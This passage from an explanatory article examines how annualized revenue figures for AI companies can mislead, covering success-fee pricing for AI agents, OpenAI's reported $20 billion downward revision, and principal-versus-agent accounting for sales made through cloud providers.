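Deloitte's examples of success fees also assume that a failed attempt is worthless to the customer, but a customer support agent often does useful work before handing over a conversation. This makes it harder to argue that a month's success fees reflect all the agent's work that month, though it is only one of several factors Deloitte considers.

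### Why annualized revenue becomes less reliable

Annualized revenue is not part of ASC 606, and companies calculate it in different ways. The usual method is to multiply one month's revenue by 12, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story from October. The Decoder reports that OpenAI multiplies four weeks of revenue by 13. Anthropic uses the same method for customers who pay by usage but multiplies monthly subscription revenue by 12, according to a Reuters Breakingviews article quoted by Willison (2026).

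These methods work fairly well for subscriptions, but success fees can change sharply from one month to the next. Suppose the retailer's fraud agent blocks 60,000 attempts in November, when Christmas shopping begins, and 20,000 in every other month. The seller earns $1.84 million over the year. Multiplying an ordinary month by 12 gives $1.72 million, which is close, but multiplying November by 12 gives $3.16 million.

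Annualizing one month's revenue from the prepaid contract can produce a figure the seller cannot reach without a new order. If the agent resolves 30,000 refund cases in June, the seller records $600,000, or $7.2 million annualized, but the whole contract is worth only $5 million.

When the fee depends on the success rate, a small drop in that rate can eliminate the seller's revenue from a customer. In Deloitte's example, a seller whose agent's success rate falls from 60% to 59% loses the whole $12,000 monthly fee, and its annualized revenue from that customer falls from $144,000 to zero. To judge whether such changes will last, investors would need to see the number of attempts, the success rate and the price separately.

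### The missing $20 billion

OpenAI's reported annualized revenue changed this autumn for a different accounting reason. In September, Axios and other outlets reported that it was about $70 billion. On 8 October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. OpenAI had given investors the higher figure to make its revenue easier to compare with Anthropic's.

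When a sale goes through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price the customer pays as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind, and Semafor puts that share at 20 cents per dollar. The table shows both methods for a $100 sale in which the cloud provider keeps $80, with an invented $5 of other costs.

| | Full price | OpenAI's share only |
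|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $20 |
| Cloud provider's cut | $80 | Not included |
| Other costs | $5 | $5 |
| Profit | $15 | $15 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 15% | 75% |

If OpenAI kept 20% of all sales through partners, a $20 billion difference would imply that customers were spending about $25 billion a year this way, of which OpenAI counted $5 billion. The total would be closer to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't count some partner sales at all, as KSL suggests is the case for sales through Amazon and Google.

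Counting the full price would also make OpenAI's losses look smaller relative to revenue. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $1.09 per dollar of revenue. If it had recorded 40% more revenue, the difference between $50 billion and $70 billion, the same loss would have been 78 cents per dollar.

Wheatley reported that AI stocks fell after the correction. Investors had reason to care because the lower figure was also below OpenAI's own expectations. However, the change in method did not mean that customers had spent less.

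Both methods comply with US rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends largely on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026). That company is the "principal" and records the full price. A company that only helps arrange the sale is an "agent" (an accounting term unrelated to AI agents) and records only its share.

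The difference in method explains only part of Anthropic's lead in revenue. A source told Axios that counting only Anthropic's share of sales through cloud providers would reduce its revenue by 6–10%. KSL's figures support this estimate, since they show that the providers keep about 16% of those sales and that the sales made up half of Anthropic's revenue last year, which implies a reduction of about 8%.

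Charging by results could make OpenAI's choice of method more important. Suppose a software company charges customers $1 for each conversation an AI agent resolves, and pays OpenAI 60 cents of that for supplying the agent. If the software company is responsible to the customer for the result, OpenAI records 60 cents. If OpenAI is responsible instead and controls the service, it could justify recording the full $1 and listing the software company's 40 cents as an expense. OpenAI's reported revenue would then be two-thirds higher, though it would still keep 60 cents.
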